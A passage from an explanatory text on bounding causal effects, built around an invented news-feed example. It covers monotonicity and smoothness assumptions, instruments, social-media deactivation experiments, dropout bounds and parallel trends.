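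To use the assumption, researchers calculate worst-case bounds for each value of v. They then raise each group's lower bound to the highest lower bound among groups with the same or a lower v, and reduce its upper bound to the lowest upper bound among groups with the same or a higher v.

Reading habit can serve as v for the feed if daily readers would like commentary at least as much as other people, on average, with or without the feed. Of the 100 people, 55 read the news daily. Seven of them are non-users who prefer commentary, and 45 are users whose Y(0) is missing, so between 7 and 52 of the 55 (13% to 95%) would prefer commentary without the feed. Among the other 45 people, 9 are non-users who prefer commentary and 15 are users whose Y(0) is missing, so the range is 20% to 53%. By assumption, the daily readers' average is at least as high as the others', so the daily readers' minimum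 rises from 13% to 20%, or from 7 people to 11. At least 4 of the users would therefore have preferred commentary anyway, and the maximum shift among users falls from 0.70 to 38/60, or 0.63.

The gain is small because only the lower ends of the two ranges were out of order. If both ends already rise with v, the assumption does not narrow the ranges.

Manski and Pepper warn against confusing a monotone instrumental variable with monotone treatment response. Using daily news reading as a monotone instrumental variable here means assuming that daily readers are keener on commentary than other people, which does not imply that reading the news daily would make anyone keener.

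They also note that the estimated range tends to be too narrow, because the method picks the highest of several estimated lower bounds, which is likely to be one that sampling error has pushed up. In their simulations, this bias increased with the number of groups and the noise in the outcome, and shrank as the sample size increased.

### What each assumption contributed in a study of schooling

Manski and Pepper used all three assumptions to study how much schooling raises wages. Their data covered 1,257 white men in the US who worked full time throughout 1994. Here, monotone treatment response means that an extra year of schooling never lowers a man's wage. Monotone treatment selection means that, at any given level of schooling, men who chose more schooling would have earned at least as much on average as men who chose less. They used scores on a military aptitude test as a monotone instrumental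 variable, assuming that men with higher scores would earn at least as much on average as men with lower scores.

Using the test score alone did little to narrow the bounds, because the worst-case bounds already rose almost steadily with the score. Manski and Pepper (1998) report in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling* that adding the assumptions about response and selection produced "fairly tight bounds".

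In *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, Okumura and Usui (2014) point out that, without the test score, the bounds from the response and selection assumptions contain almost every published estimate of the return to schooling. The bounds therefore don't help much in choosing between estimates. Using the 2000 wave of the same survey, Okumura and Usui add the assumption of concavity, which means that each further year of schooling raises wages by no more than the year before.

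Adding concavity to their assumptions of response and selection reduced the upper bounds to between 39% and 80% of what they were without it. Adding selection to response and concavity reduced them to between 14% and 28%. The assumption about who stays in school (selection) therefore limited the estimated return more than concavity did. The lower bound was zero throughout, so this was not a test of whether schooling raises wages at all.

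### A hidden restriction on why people choose

In *Monotonicity and the Roy Model*, Chevalier and Lanot (2004) argue that the response and selection assumptions restrict people's behaviour more than they seem to. They use the Roy model, a standard economic model in which each person picks whichever of two options pays them more. Here the options are more education or less, and wages under the two are jointly normal.

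Strict monotone treatment response would make this model trivial: if education never lowered anyone's wage, nobody would have a reason to turn it down. Chevalier and Lanot therefore require only that the average wage be no lower with education than without it. Adding monotone treatment selection still forces

σ₀/σ₁ ≤ ρ ≤ min(σ₁/σ₀, 1),

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of wages without and with education, and ρ is the correlation between a person's two possible wages. Wages without education must therefore vary no more than wages with it. If σ₀ is 80% of σ₁, the correlation must be at least 0.8. As the two standard deviations approach each other, practically everyone in the model gets an education.

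The restrictions change if education also has a cost that differs between people, because monotone treatment selection then depends on how costs are related to wages. The assumption can be impossible to satisfy. In one of the paper's examples, it requires ρ to be exactly 0.75, but the other correlations in the model limit ρ to at most 0.5.

People may choose an option because they would do badly without it. Someone might sign up for the news feed because she has never liked commentary and hopes the feed will find columnists she likes. Users like her have a low baseline and a large shift. If there are enough of them, the users' baseline falls below 40%, and the supposed maximum of 30 points is too low.

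The formula doesn't apply to the feed, because people don't choose a news feed to maximise their taste for commentary. The Roy model, with its normal distributions, is also only one account of how people choose. Still, the criticism shows that monotone treatment selection can conflict with an ordinary reason for signing up, and comparing users with non-users won't reveal the conflict.

### Preferences may not have one direction

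Monotone treatment response is harder to defend for a personalised feed than for schooling, because personalisation can push people in opposite directions by showing more opinion pieces to readers who open them and more plain reports to readers who open those. In case B of the earlier table, shifts in both directions partly cancel, leaving an average of 20 points. That average still lies within [0, 0.70], but an analyst who knew it and assumed monotone treatment response would conclude that the feed had changed a fifth of its users, when it had changed half.

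For the average alone, it is enough to make the weaker assumption that shifts towards commentary at least balance shifts away from it. But this assumes that the average shift isn't negative, which is what the analyst wanted to find out.

A better fix may be to change the outcome to how strongly each reader holds to her January preference, and to assume that the feed never weakens it. This assumption suits a feed that gives people more of whatever they open, but not one that mixes in unfamiliar material. The approach also requires a January survey, and its result is about whether the feed entrenches tastes, not whether it favours commentary.

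The direction of influence can also change over time. Kim and colleagues limited their analysis of Job Corps to 40 weeks of training, because earnings may stop rising after a long period of training. A feed might increase a reader's taste for commentary for three months but leave her tired of it after twelve. Or she may notice that the feed is steering her and turn against columnists. An argument for assuming monotone treatment response at three months may therefore not support assuming it at twelve.

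Finally, tastes often have several dimensions. Suppose researchers ask readers how they would ideally divide an hour between commentary, plain reporting and sport. The minutes always add up to 60, so a feed that raises one of them must lower another. An analyst can assume a direction for each, but then has to defend several assumptions instead of one. The same problem arises with self-selection, since people who sign up may like commentary more than non-users do and sport less. The conditions also need an order. "Feed" and "no feed" have an obvious one, but two rival feeds don't, so the analyst has to choose a direction for that comparison separately.

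### Limiting the size of a difference instead of its direction

Smoothness assumptions leave the direction open and limit how much an outcome can differ between similar situations. They can help when a condition never occurs in the data, for instance because everyone has the feed. Kim and colleagues apply the idea to the amount of treatment. Write g(t, s) for the average outcome that people who actually chose amount s would have if they received amount t. They assume

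|g(t, s) − g(t′, s)| ≤ B · |t − t′|,

so that each unit of treatment changes the average by at most B.

Suppose 20 of the 60 feed users spend one hour a week on it and 40 spend five hours, and that 10 of the one-hour users and 32 of the five-hour users prefer commentary. (These figures are also invented, and add up to the same 42.) If each weekly hour can change the share who prefer commentary by at most 10 points, the one-hour users' baseline is within 10 points of their observed 50%, or between 40% and 60%. The five-hour users' baseline is within 50 points of their observed 80%, or between 30% and 100%. Over all 60 users, the baseline is between 33% and 87%, and the average shift is in [−0.17, 0.37]. These bounds are about half as wide as the worst-case bounds and use no data on non-users. But they always include zero, because limiting the size of an effect doesn't rule out there being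 no effect.

Smoothness can also strengthen the monotonicity assumptions. If, without the feed, the five-hour users would have liked commentary at least as much as the one-hour users, their baseline is also at least 40%. Adding monotone treatment response puts the average shift in [0, 0.30]. This happens to match the earlier result, but it requires no non-users. Without the smoothness assumption, the upper end would return to 0.70.

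B is hard to choose because it is a limit on how strongly the feed influences people, which is what researchers want to find out. Kim and colleagues accept that the choice often involves a subjective belief about the largest possible effect. They suggest using earlier experiments where these exist, and repeating the analysis with different values of B.

Khan and colleagues apply smoothness to similarity between people instead. Let μ(x) be the average outcome under one condition for people with characteristics x, and let d measure how different two sets of characteristics are. They assume that |μ(x₁) − μ(x₂)| ≤ L · d(x₁, x₂). If the data never show people of type x under that condition, each observed type x_j still limits their outcome:

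μ(x_j) − L · d(x, x_j) ≤ μ(x) ≤ μ(x_j) + L · d(x, x_j).

The highest of these lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits are the bounds.

One of their test cases uses 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page from a single hour in May 2009. They consider rules that stop showing certain articles to readers who seem unlikely to click on them. Such a rule would leave no record of how those readers respond to the missing articles, but similar readers just above the cut-off would still see them. If everybody has the news feed, there are no similar readers without it, so only a limit on the effect of each hour, like the one Kim and colleagues use, can help.

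Data can show that L is too small. Khan and colleagues showed this on a standard yeast dataset for which they knew the true answer. With L = 2, the fitted outcomes stayed within the limit in almost all samples of 5,000 records but in only about 11% of samples of 10,000. With L between 3 and 5, they always stayed within it, and at 10,000 records the bounds contained the true value, give or take 0.01, at least 97% of the time. However, this check uses only recorded outcomes. If the limit fails for people nobody has observed under the relevant condition, the bounds can miss the true value without any sign of it in the data.

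## Experiments and instruments that take the system away

Researchers can fill in for the baseline they lack with assumptions about direction and smoothness, but they can also collect some of the missing data by getting users to go without the system. They can rarely force anyone to stop using it, so they usually control only the chance that a person uses it. An instrument is something that changes whether people use the system and affects their preferences in no other way. With a good instrument, the bounds on a feed's influence can exclude zero without any assumption about the direction of that influence.

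### Holdouts, payments and outages

A company can create an instrument by withholding a feature from a holdout, a random fraction of its customers. Outside researchers can't do that, but they can pay a random half of their participants to deactivate their accounts. An outage may also serve as an instrument if it cuts off some users but not others.

*Going beyond LATE* (Chen, Flores and Flores-Lagunes, 2016) sets out the usual conditions. Z is 1 for people offered money to leave the feed and 0 for everyone else.

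- Independence: getting the offer is unrelated to a person's Y(0) and Y(1), and to whether they would use the feed with or without an offer.
- Exclusion: the offer affects a person's preference only by changing whether they use the feed.
- Relevance: the offer changes how many people use the feed.
- No defiers: the offer doesn't make anyone use the feed who would otherwise have stayed away.

Randomising the offer ensures independence but not exclusion. For example, an offer of money to give up a feed might make people think harder about their reading habits even if they turn it down. An outage can violate both conditions. Feeds may be most likely to crash when a big story draws heavy traffic, and losing the feed on such a day could affect people's tastes simply by annoying them. Outages are also short, and an afternoon without opinion pieces is poor evidence of what six months without them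 would do.

A holdout that begins at sign-up avoids most of these problems, though some people in it may still get access. In the Job Corps experiment, which Chen and colleagues analyse, the rules barred the control group from the training programme for three years, but about 1.4% of them enrolled during that time because of staff errors.

If nobody randomised the instrument, independence may hold only roughly. Suppose the feed comes preinstalled on one brand of phone, whose owners like commentary a little more than other people. Ban and Kédagni (2021), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects with Imperfect Instruments*, derive bounds for such cases. They assume that the instrument and the treatment are correlated with the potential outcomes in the same direction, so that phone owners and feed users both lean towards commentary or both away from it. The resulting bounds are never wider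 than the worst-case bounds, but Ban and Kédagni have no proof that they are sharp.

### Bounds on the baseline

Manski's 1990 paper also derived bounds for the case with an instrument. Take everyone with the same value z of Z. Their average baseline splits into a recorded part and a missing part:

E[Y(0) | Z = z] = P(Y = 1, D = 0 | Z = z) + E[Y(0) | D = 1, Z = z] · P(D = 1 | Z = z)

The average baseline of users, in the last term, could be anything from 0 to 1. Independence and exclusion together make the left-hand side the same for every z, so it equals the population baseline E[Y(0)]. Therefore, for each z,

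P(Y = 1, D = 0 | Z = z) ≤ E[Y(0)] ≤ P(Y = 1, D = 0 | Z = z) + P(D = 1 | Z = z).

The population baseline must satisfy all of these inequalities, so its lower bound is the highest of the lower limits and its upper bound is the lowest of the upper limits.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that researchers randomly offer people money to leave the news feed, and use falls from 60% to 20%. Of everyone who gets the offer, 36% are non-users who prefer commentary and 16% are users who prefer it. Suppose also, for now, that leaving the feed gives people the taste they would have had if they had never joined.

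Without the offer, the bounds on the population baseline are [0.16, 0.76], as before. With the offer, they are 0.36 and 0.36 + 0.20, or [0.36, 0.56], where the width of 0.20 is the share of people who still use the feed after the offer. The second interval is inside the first, so it is the final bound. An offer that nobody refused would point-identify the baseline.

The *usual users* are the 60% who use the feed when nobody pays them to leave. Their baseline b satisfies E[Y(0)] = 0.16 + 0.60b, so b lies between (0.36 − 0.16)/0.60 ≈ 0.33 and (0.56 − 0.16)/0.60 ≈ 0.67. Since 70% of them prefer commentary when they have the feed, their average induced shift is between 0.03 and 0.37. The feed has therefore moved its users towards commentary on average, which the worst-case bounds could never establish.

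Manski's derivation uses only the equality of the average baselines. The full independence in the list of conditions is a stronger assumption, and Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl showed in 1997 that it can narrow the bounds on the average effect when the outcome is yes-or-no. They found the bounds by linear programming, which searches all the possible mixes of people for the largest and smallest effects consistent with the data. Chen and colleagues explain that Balke and Pearl's bounds are the same as Manski's if there are no defiers.

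### Who leaves for money

If there are no defiers, 100 people fall into three groups based on how they respond to the offer. Forty are non-joiners, who don't use the feed with or without the offer. Another 40 are leavers, who use it unless someone pays them to stop, and the other 20 are stayers, who use it even when offered payment to stop.

Without the offer, 42 users, leavers and stayers combined, prefer commentary. With the offer, only the stayers still use the feed, and 16 of them prefer commentary, so 26 leavers must prefer it when they have the feed. Also with the offer, 36 non-users prefer commentary. Of these, 16 are non-joiners, so the other 20 are leavers who prefer commentary when they don't have the feed.

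| Group | People | Prefer commentary with the feed | Prefer commentary without the feed | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-joiners | 40 | 0 to 40 | 16 | −0.40 to 0.60 |
| Leavers | 40 | 26 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Stayers | 20 | 16 | 0 to 20 | −0.20 to 0.80 |

The data determine the leavers' average shift, which economists call the local average treatment effect. It is 15 points, the 6-point difference between people without the offer (58%) and people with it (52%) divided by the 40-point fall in use.

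The table also shows why the usual users' shift has to be positive. The feed adds six people who prefer commentary among the leavers, and it can have turned at most four stayers away from commentary, because only four of them prefer plain reporting. If use had fallen only to 30%, and more stayers had preferred plain reporting, the bounds could easily have included zero.

The stayers are likely to include the heaviest users, who would lose most by leaving. They may also be the people a critic of the feed worries about most, and the experiment provides almost no evidence about them. Assuming that they react as the leavers do is risky. Marx (2020), in *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model*, gives an example from Oregon, where officials extended public health insurance to a random group of uninsured adults on low incomes. Earlier work assumed a linear trend across groups and predicted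 that insurance would reduce emergency room visits among people who would not take it up. Marx instead assumed, roughly, that people would rank similarly in their use of emergency rooms with and without insurance. He predicted an increase for most of the outcomes he studied.

Even the effect of a smaller payment is uncertain. If half the money would persuade only 20 of the 40 leavers, the average shift among those 20 could be anywhere from −0.70 to 1, depending on which 20 left. Marx uses the similar example of a smaller subsidy to explain why an experiment's average may not apply to a policy that reaches only some of the same people.

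Paying people to leave the feed also can't show how the non-joiners would react to it, so we still know only that the average effect over the whole population lies in [−0.14, 0.46]. Measuring their reaction would take an experiment that offers the feed to people who don't have it.

### Combining the offer with assumptions about direction

The earlier assumptions now reduce less of the uncertainty, because the offer has already identified the shift among the leavers. Monotone treatment response rules out a negative shift among the stayers, so the six extra people among the leavers are a minimum for all 60 usual users, which raises the lower end to 6/60, or 0.10. Monotone treatment selection puts the usual users' baseline at 40% or higher, which lowers the upper end to 0.30.

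| Assumption added to the offer | Usual users' average shift |
|---|---|
| None | [0.03, 0.37] |
| Monotone treatment response | [0.10, 0.37] |
| Monotone treatment selection | [0.03, 0.30] |
| Both | [0.10, 0.30] |
| Both, with stayers also compared with non-users who got the offer | [0.10, 0.22] |

The last row applies the selection assumption among people who got the offer. Of the 80 non-users in that group, 45% prefer commentary. If the 20 stayers would have preferred commentary at least as often as these non-users had they not used the feed, at least 9 of them would have preferred it. At least 29 of the 60 usual users would then have preferred commentary without the feed, so the feed accounts for the preference of at most 13.

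The offer also makes the response assumption partly testable. A negative average shift among the leavers would have shown that the feed puts some people off commentary, which the assumption rules out. Chen and colleagues assume only that the average effects in the three groups don't have opposite signs, then take the sign from the group whose effect they can measure. This allows individuals to react in either direction, so it suits a personalised feed better than the strict version does. For the news feed, this weaker assumption gives the same lower end of 0.10.

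There is also some evidence on selection. Without the feed, 50% of the leavers prefer commentary, compared with 40% of the non-joiners. If people who can be paid to leave like commentary more than people who never joined do, the stayers probably do too, though nobody has observed them without the feed.

Chen and colleagues used both kinds of assumption on Job Corps, where about 73% of the people allowed to enrol did so. In their narrowest bounds, the programme raised participants' weekly earnings four years later by between $28.67 and $43.47. For all eligible applicants, the range was much wider, from $24.61 to $201.04. Only about 11% of participants would have enrolled even if assigned to the control group, so little was missing from the participants' baseline, meaning their earnings without the programme. But more than a quarter of applicants would never have enrolled, and the experiment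 had no data on what they would have earned if they had. Likewise, a study that removes a feed can measure the feed's effect on its users much better than its effect on everyone.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran the largest deactivation experiment, reported in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and a separate group of Instagram users, and randomly assigned some of them to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Deactivating had little or no effect on their political views, their dislike of opposing parties or their beliefs about election fraud.

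The experiment compares an "off" group, which had no account on the platform for six weeks, with a control group, which had none for the first week and then returned for five. For views that change within a few weeks, this comes close to measuring what current users would think if they stopped using the platform.

Despite the null result, leaving the platforms seems to have improved people's mood slightly. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a deactivation study during the 2022 French presidential election, also found slightly higher well-being among people who left Facebook, and estimates the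 effect at 0.05 standard deviations when it pools the results of several studies. Mood isn't a preference, but the improvement makes it less likely that participants ignored their instructions.

Political effects have varied between studies. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarisation. Leaving it in 2020 may have reduced votes for Donald Trump, but that effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers set in advance.

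### Changing the feed instead of removing it

Other experiments in 2020 left people on the platforms and changed what they saw. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced the default feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with posts in reverse chronological order. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the study found no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the effects were measured between two weeks and three months after the start, and that the measurements exclude any effect ranking has by changing what other people post.

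A chronological feed isn't neutral. On both platforms, it contained more political material and more untrustworthy material than the default feed, and on Facebook it contained less uncivil material. The study is about the baseline "Facebook without ranking", and its null result could hide two opposing effects. For instance, less incivility might soften people's opinions while more untrustworthy material hardens them.

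In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced only one feature of the system, cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. This had no measurable effect on eight attitudes they had chosen in advance, including dislike of the other side and belief in false claims. These users still saw about two-thirds of the like-minded content, so the result doesn't bound what their attitudes would have been without any. To get that bound, an analyst would have to assume a limit on how much the remaining content could affect attitudes, as in the smoothness assumptions.

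### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The seven-week experiment on X is unusual because it tested both switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off. Before assigning feeds at random, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants whether they already used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, or the chronological one. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed and 1,206 on the chronological one.

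Switching the algorithm on made people who had started on the chronological feed 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. An index of all the questions on policy and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties didn't change.

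Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. Among people who lost the algorithm, the index rose by 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Simply reversing the algorithm's influence would have lowered the index by about 0.12, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of that size.

The likely reason is that people who switch the algorithm off keep the list of followed accounts that it helped to build. Participants whose algorithm was switched on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, those feeds contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout.

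The two groups of users also differed before the experiment. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could lead people both to choose a different feed and to react differently to it.

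In both halves of the experiment, the "off" condition was a chronological feed on X. People who started on that feed and kept it show what such users would have thought without seven weeks of the algorithmic feed. But the algorithmic feed was the default, so many of them had probably seen it before. For people who started on the algorithmic feed, the experiment measures the effect of seven weeks without it after an unknown period of use.

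### Stopping now and never having started

The calculations for the paid offer assumed that leavers end up with the taste they would have had if they had never joined. The results from X are a reason to doubt this. Write Y(stop) for a person's preference after leaving and Y(never) for the preference they would have had without ever joining. Then

Y(1) − Y(never) = [Y(1) − Y(stop)] + [Y(stop) − Y(never)].

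A deactivation experiment measures only the first bracket. The second is the influence that remains after someone leaves, and it can be large even when the first is zero. If a feed gives its readers a lasting taste for commentary, paying them to leave will change nothing, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the feed had no influence.

For the news feed, the leavers' 15 points are the effect of staying on the feed rather than stopping. After stopping, 50% of leavers still prefer commentary. Suppose the feed's earlier influence accounts for up to 10 of those 50 percentage points and left nobody with a lasting dislike of commentary. Then between 16 and 20 of the 40 leavers would have preferred commentary if they had never joined, and the usual users' average shift since joining lies in [0.03, 0.43] instead of [0.03, 0.37]. Only the upper end changes, because a lasting influence toward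 commentary makes the experiment understate the shift. If leavers had instead grown tired of columnists and stayed tired after stopping, the experiment would overstate the shift and the lower end would fall.

Paying people to stay away from the system for longer helps only if its influence fades. A holdout that starts at sign-up measures Y(never) directly, but it covers only people who sign up after it begins.

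### Dropout

Some participants never answer the final questionnaire, and the missing ones may differ between the two groups. A method David Lee proposed in 2009, which Marx summarises, bounds the effect among people who would answer in either group. It assumes that being assigned to one of the groups never makes anyone more likely to answer.

Suppose researchers assign 100 users to keep the feed and 100 to leave it, and everyone complies. In the first group, 80 answer and 56 of them prefer commentary. In the second, 72 answer and 36 of them prefer it. The raw difference is 70% − 50%, or 20 points. If leaving the feed never makes anyone more willing to answer, then all 72 leavers who answered would also have answered if they had kept the feed, and about 8 of the 80 who kept it answered only because they kept it, though the researchers can't tell which 8.

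If all 8 prefer commentary, removing them leaves 48 out of 72 who prefer it, or 67%, and an effect of 17 points. If all 8 prefer plain reporting, removing them leaves 56 out of 72 who prefer commentary, or 78%, and an effect of 28 points. The Lee bounds are therefore [0.17, 0.28]. Worst-case bounds for all 100 people in each group would be [−0.08, 0.40]. The Lee bounds are narrower partly because they leave out people who would never answer or would answer only if they kept the feed. If the feed made some people so absorbed in politics that they stopped answering questionnaires, the result would miss that influence.

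In the experiment on X, 22.7% of participants who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who kept theirs. By the same calculation, the researchers would have to remove only about 2% of the answers from people who kept their feed. Gauthier and colleagues report that Lee bounds don't change their conclusions. But similar dropout rates are less reassuring if the assumption about direction is wrong. Some people might quit because they lost the algorithm and others because they had to use it, and the two effects would offset each other in the totals.

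### Payment and substitution

Paying people to leave can violate exclusion if the money or the request itself changes what they say they prefer. The news feed bounds are sensitive to even small violations. If the offer directly made only 2 in 100 people stop saying they prefer commentary, the population baseline could be as high as 0.58 and the usual users' baseline as high as 0.70, so the usual users' shift could be zero. The leavers' 15-point shift is less sensitive, since the offer would have to directly affect 6 in 100 people to explain the whole difference between those with and without it.

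One solution is to pay both groups equally, as an experiment on X did. Participants earned $2.50 for sticking to their assigned feed and completing the final survey, so gratitude for the money should affect both groups alike. Both groups also had the same reason to exaggerate their compliance. About 85% said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who ran a browser extension that recorded the setting, the figure was 89%.

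People who leave one system may also move to another. Suppose half of the 40 leavers switch to a rival feed that influences their taste as the old one did. Their preferences don't change, so the whole difference of six people comes from the 20 who read no feed. If the feed affects both halves equally, its effect compared with no feed is 30 points (6/20) instead of 15 (6/40). The 15-point figure is still correct for the effect of closing this one feed while its rivals stay open.

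### Several flaws at once

A real study may suffer from refusal, dropout and payment effects together, and in simple cases the allowances for them add up. Suppose 2 of the 80 non-users who got the offer never answer, 35 of the other 78 prefer commentary, and everyone else answers. The population baseline is then in [0.35, 0.57], and the usual users' shift is still at least 0.017. Now suppose the offer may also have directly changed the preference of up to 1 in 100 people. The population baseline is then in [0.34, 0.58], and the shift may be zero, which neither flaw alone would have made possible.

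In more complicated cases, the flaws interact and deriving the bounds by hand becomes impractical. *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs* (Cooper, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved version of autobounds, a program that derives them automatically. The user supplies the quantity of interest, a diagram of what can affect what, any further assumptions, and the data. The program sorts people into types by how they would respond in every possible situation, as the offer sorted them into non-joiners, leavers and stayers. It then searches for the mixes of types that fit the data and the assumptions, and reports the smallest and largest values of the quantity among those mixes.

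The number of types grows quickly. For the news feed, a user can respond to the offer in four ways (including defiance), and a yes-or-no preference can respond to the feed in four ways, which makes 16 types. If the offer can also affect preferences directly, there are 64. If the offer and the feed can also affect whether the user answers the final questionnaire, there are 1,024. The program removes redundant types where it can.

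Cooper and colleagues also relax an assumption gradually by letting it fail for a limited share of people. They tried this on a study of whether voting is habit-forming. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, a random group of voters got a letter warning that their neighbours would learn whether they had voted. The study used the letter as an instrument for voting in the primary and looked at turnout that November. But people may have remembered the letter in November and voted because of it, which would violate exclusion.

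The letter led only about 8% of people to vote in the primary when they otherwise wouldn't have, and it raised November turnout by about one percentage point. The claim about habits therefore depends on that small increase. Once Cooper and colleagues allowed the letter to directly affect the November votes of slightly more than 1% of people, the bounds on the habit effect included zero. An estimate based on a payment that persuades few people to leave a feed would be just as fragile.

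The program can also show that an instrument is invalid. One analysis of the Vietnam War used insurgents' control of a village in July 1969 as an instrument for bombing, and their control in December as the outcome. In some groups of similar villages, July control varied a lot and bombing hardly varied, yet December control differed sharply. Bombing couldn't explain that difference, so either earlier control affected later control directly or something else affected both. Similarly, an offer to leave a feed would be an invalid instrument if it changed many people's preferences when hardly anyone had left.

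The program can't determine whether 1% is a realistic allowance for a direct effect. It also divides continuous outcomes, such as minutes of reading per day, into bins, and Cooper and colleagues give no general limit on the error this causes.

When the bounds are wide, the program can display two imaginary worlds, one producing each end. In the voting study, the average effect over all voters was between −0.52 and 0.40. The two worlds it displayed were identical for people who voted because of the letter and differed only for those it could not influence. In the world at the lower end, more than half of all voters would ignore the letter, and voting in the primary would put them off voting in November. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an analyst who finds such a world implausible could add that judgement as an assumption and recalculate the bounds.

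## Limiting how fast preferences could have drifted

Worst-case bounds allow users' average baseline to jump from 0 to 1 in one month and back the next. The tastes of a large group rarely change that fast, so researchers can narrow the bounds by capping how fast the baseline could have changed. The cap needs a known starting point, which is the users' observed preference just before they adopt the feed.

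### A cone of possible baselines

Let b₀ be the share of users who preferred commentary when they adopted the feed, b_t their average baseline t months later, and m the most it can move in a month, in either direction:

|b_{t+1} − b_t| ≤ m for every month t.

The baseline is within m of b₀ after one month and within 2m after two. After t months,

b₀ − m·t ≤ b_t ≤ b₀ + m·t,

cut off at 0 and 1 because b_t is a share. On a chart, these limits form a cone that opens out from b₀. The bounds are sharp, because a steady drift from b₀ can reach any value inside the cone. With p_t again the observed share, the average induced shift, p_t − b_t, lies within m·t of p_t − b₀.

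Suppose 45% of users preferred commentary when they adopted the feed, and the baseline moves by at most two percentage points a month (both figures are again invented). After six months, the baseline is between 33% and 57%. Since 70% of users now prefer commentary, the feed has moved its users towards commentary by between 13 and 37 percentage points on average. This conclusion requires no experiment, no data on non-users and no assumption about the direction of the feed's influence.

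A cap also limits how much the feed's influence can have grown. Between months three and six, the observed share rose from 60% to 70%, while the baseline moved by at most six points, so the shift grew by between 4 and 16 points. Without a cap, the shift could have changed by anything from −90 to 110 points. Comparing the separate bounds for the two dates, [0.09, 0.21] and [0.13, 0.37], would seem to allow the shift to have shrunk from 21 points to 13. But the baseline would then have had to rise by 18 points in three months, three times what the cap allows.

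The cap applies only to the average, so individual readers can change their minds every week as long as the changes in each direction nearly cancel out. Bounding one reader's path takes a model of her choices, such as those Gao and Wang (2025) use in *Identification of Nonlinear Dynamic Panels under Partial Stationarity*, where unobserved shocks have the same distribution in every period.

### Why long-run influence is the hardest to establish

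Critics may doubt the two-point cap. The breakdown point is how far the cap can be loosened before the sign of the shift becomes uncertain. The lower end of the shift reaches zero when m = (p_t − b₀)/t, which at month six is 25/6, or about 4.2 points a month. If the feed had no effect, its users' taste would have moved that fast on average, in the same direction, for six months without it.

The breakdown point falls as time passes. The table assumes that the observed share stays at 70%.

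| Month | Baseline, at most 2 points a month | Average shift | Breakdown point (points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | [0.33, 0.57] | [0.13, 0.37] | 4.2 |
| 12 | [0.21, 0.69] | [0.01, 0.49] | 2.1 |
| 13 | [0.19, 0.71] | [−0.01, 0.51] | 1.9 |
| 24 | [0, 0.93] | [−0.23, 0.70] | 1.0 |
| 36 | [0, 1] | [−0.30, 0.70] | 0.7 |

From month 13, the bounds no longer determine the sign of the effect, and by month 36 only the worst-case bounds remain. A further rise in the observed share would delay the loss of the sign until month 28 at the latest. From then on, drift within the cap could explain even a 55-point rise, the most possible, which would mean every user had come to prefer commentary.

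Slow influence is even harder to establish. Suppose the baseline never moves and the feed raises the share by one point a month. After two years it has raised the share by 24 points, but a cap of two points a month allows 48 points of drift. An analyst using that cap could not establish whether the feed had raised or lowered the share, however long the study ran.

The cone may give too much weight to an extreme path, since a baseline is unlikely to move at top speed in the same direction every month. *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends* (Kwon and Roth, 2024) explores Bayesian alternatives, which weight possible paths by their probability. If the monthly movements were independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of two points, most of them would cancel out, and the 95% range for the total drift wouldn't reach 25 points until month 41. But this result depends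 heavily on the movements being independent, and an election campaign can push tastes the same way for months.

### Following the non-users too

Non-users live through the same months without the feed, so their drift is evidence about what the users' drift would have been. Suppose 36% of non-users preferred commentary when the users adopted the feed, compared with 40% six months later. The parallel-trends assumption is that, without the feed, the users' average would have changed by the same amount as the non-users'. The users' baseline is then 49%, and their average shift is

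(0.70 − 0.45) − (0.40 − 0.36) = 0.21.

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. Unlike the raw comparison of users with non-users, it accounts for a permanent gap in taste between the two groups, but not for events that affect them differently. An election, for example, might well excite people who already enjoy commentary more than it excites people who don't.

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, write the estimate at each date as a sum:

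β_t = τ_t + δ_t

Here β_t is the difference-in-differences figure, τ_t is the average shift the feed caused among users, and δ_t is the difference in trends between users and non-users that would have arisen without the feed. If users would have moved ten points towards commentary without the feed while non-users moved four, δ₆ is six points and the feed accounts for only 15 of the 21 points in β₆.

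Researchers often test whether the two groups moved in parallel before adoption and, if they find no significant difference, assume the groups would have stayed parallel without it. Rambachan and Roth warn that these tests can easily miss a real difference, and that relying on an analysis only if it passes such a test distorts the results. Suppose researchers survey fresh samples of 1,000 future users and 1,000 non-users every month. The monthly change in the gap between the groups has a standard error of about three points, so a gap that widens by one point a month would be hard to distinguish from a constant one. Over six months, that widening would account for six points of the estimated effect.

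### Letting the trends differ

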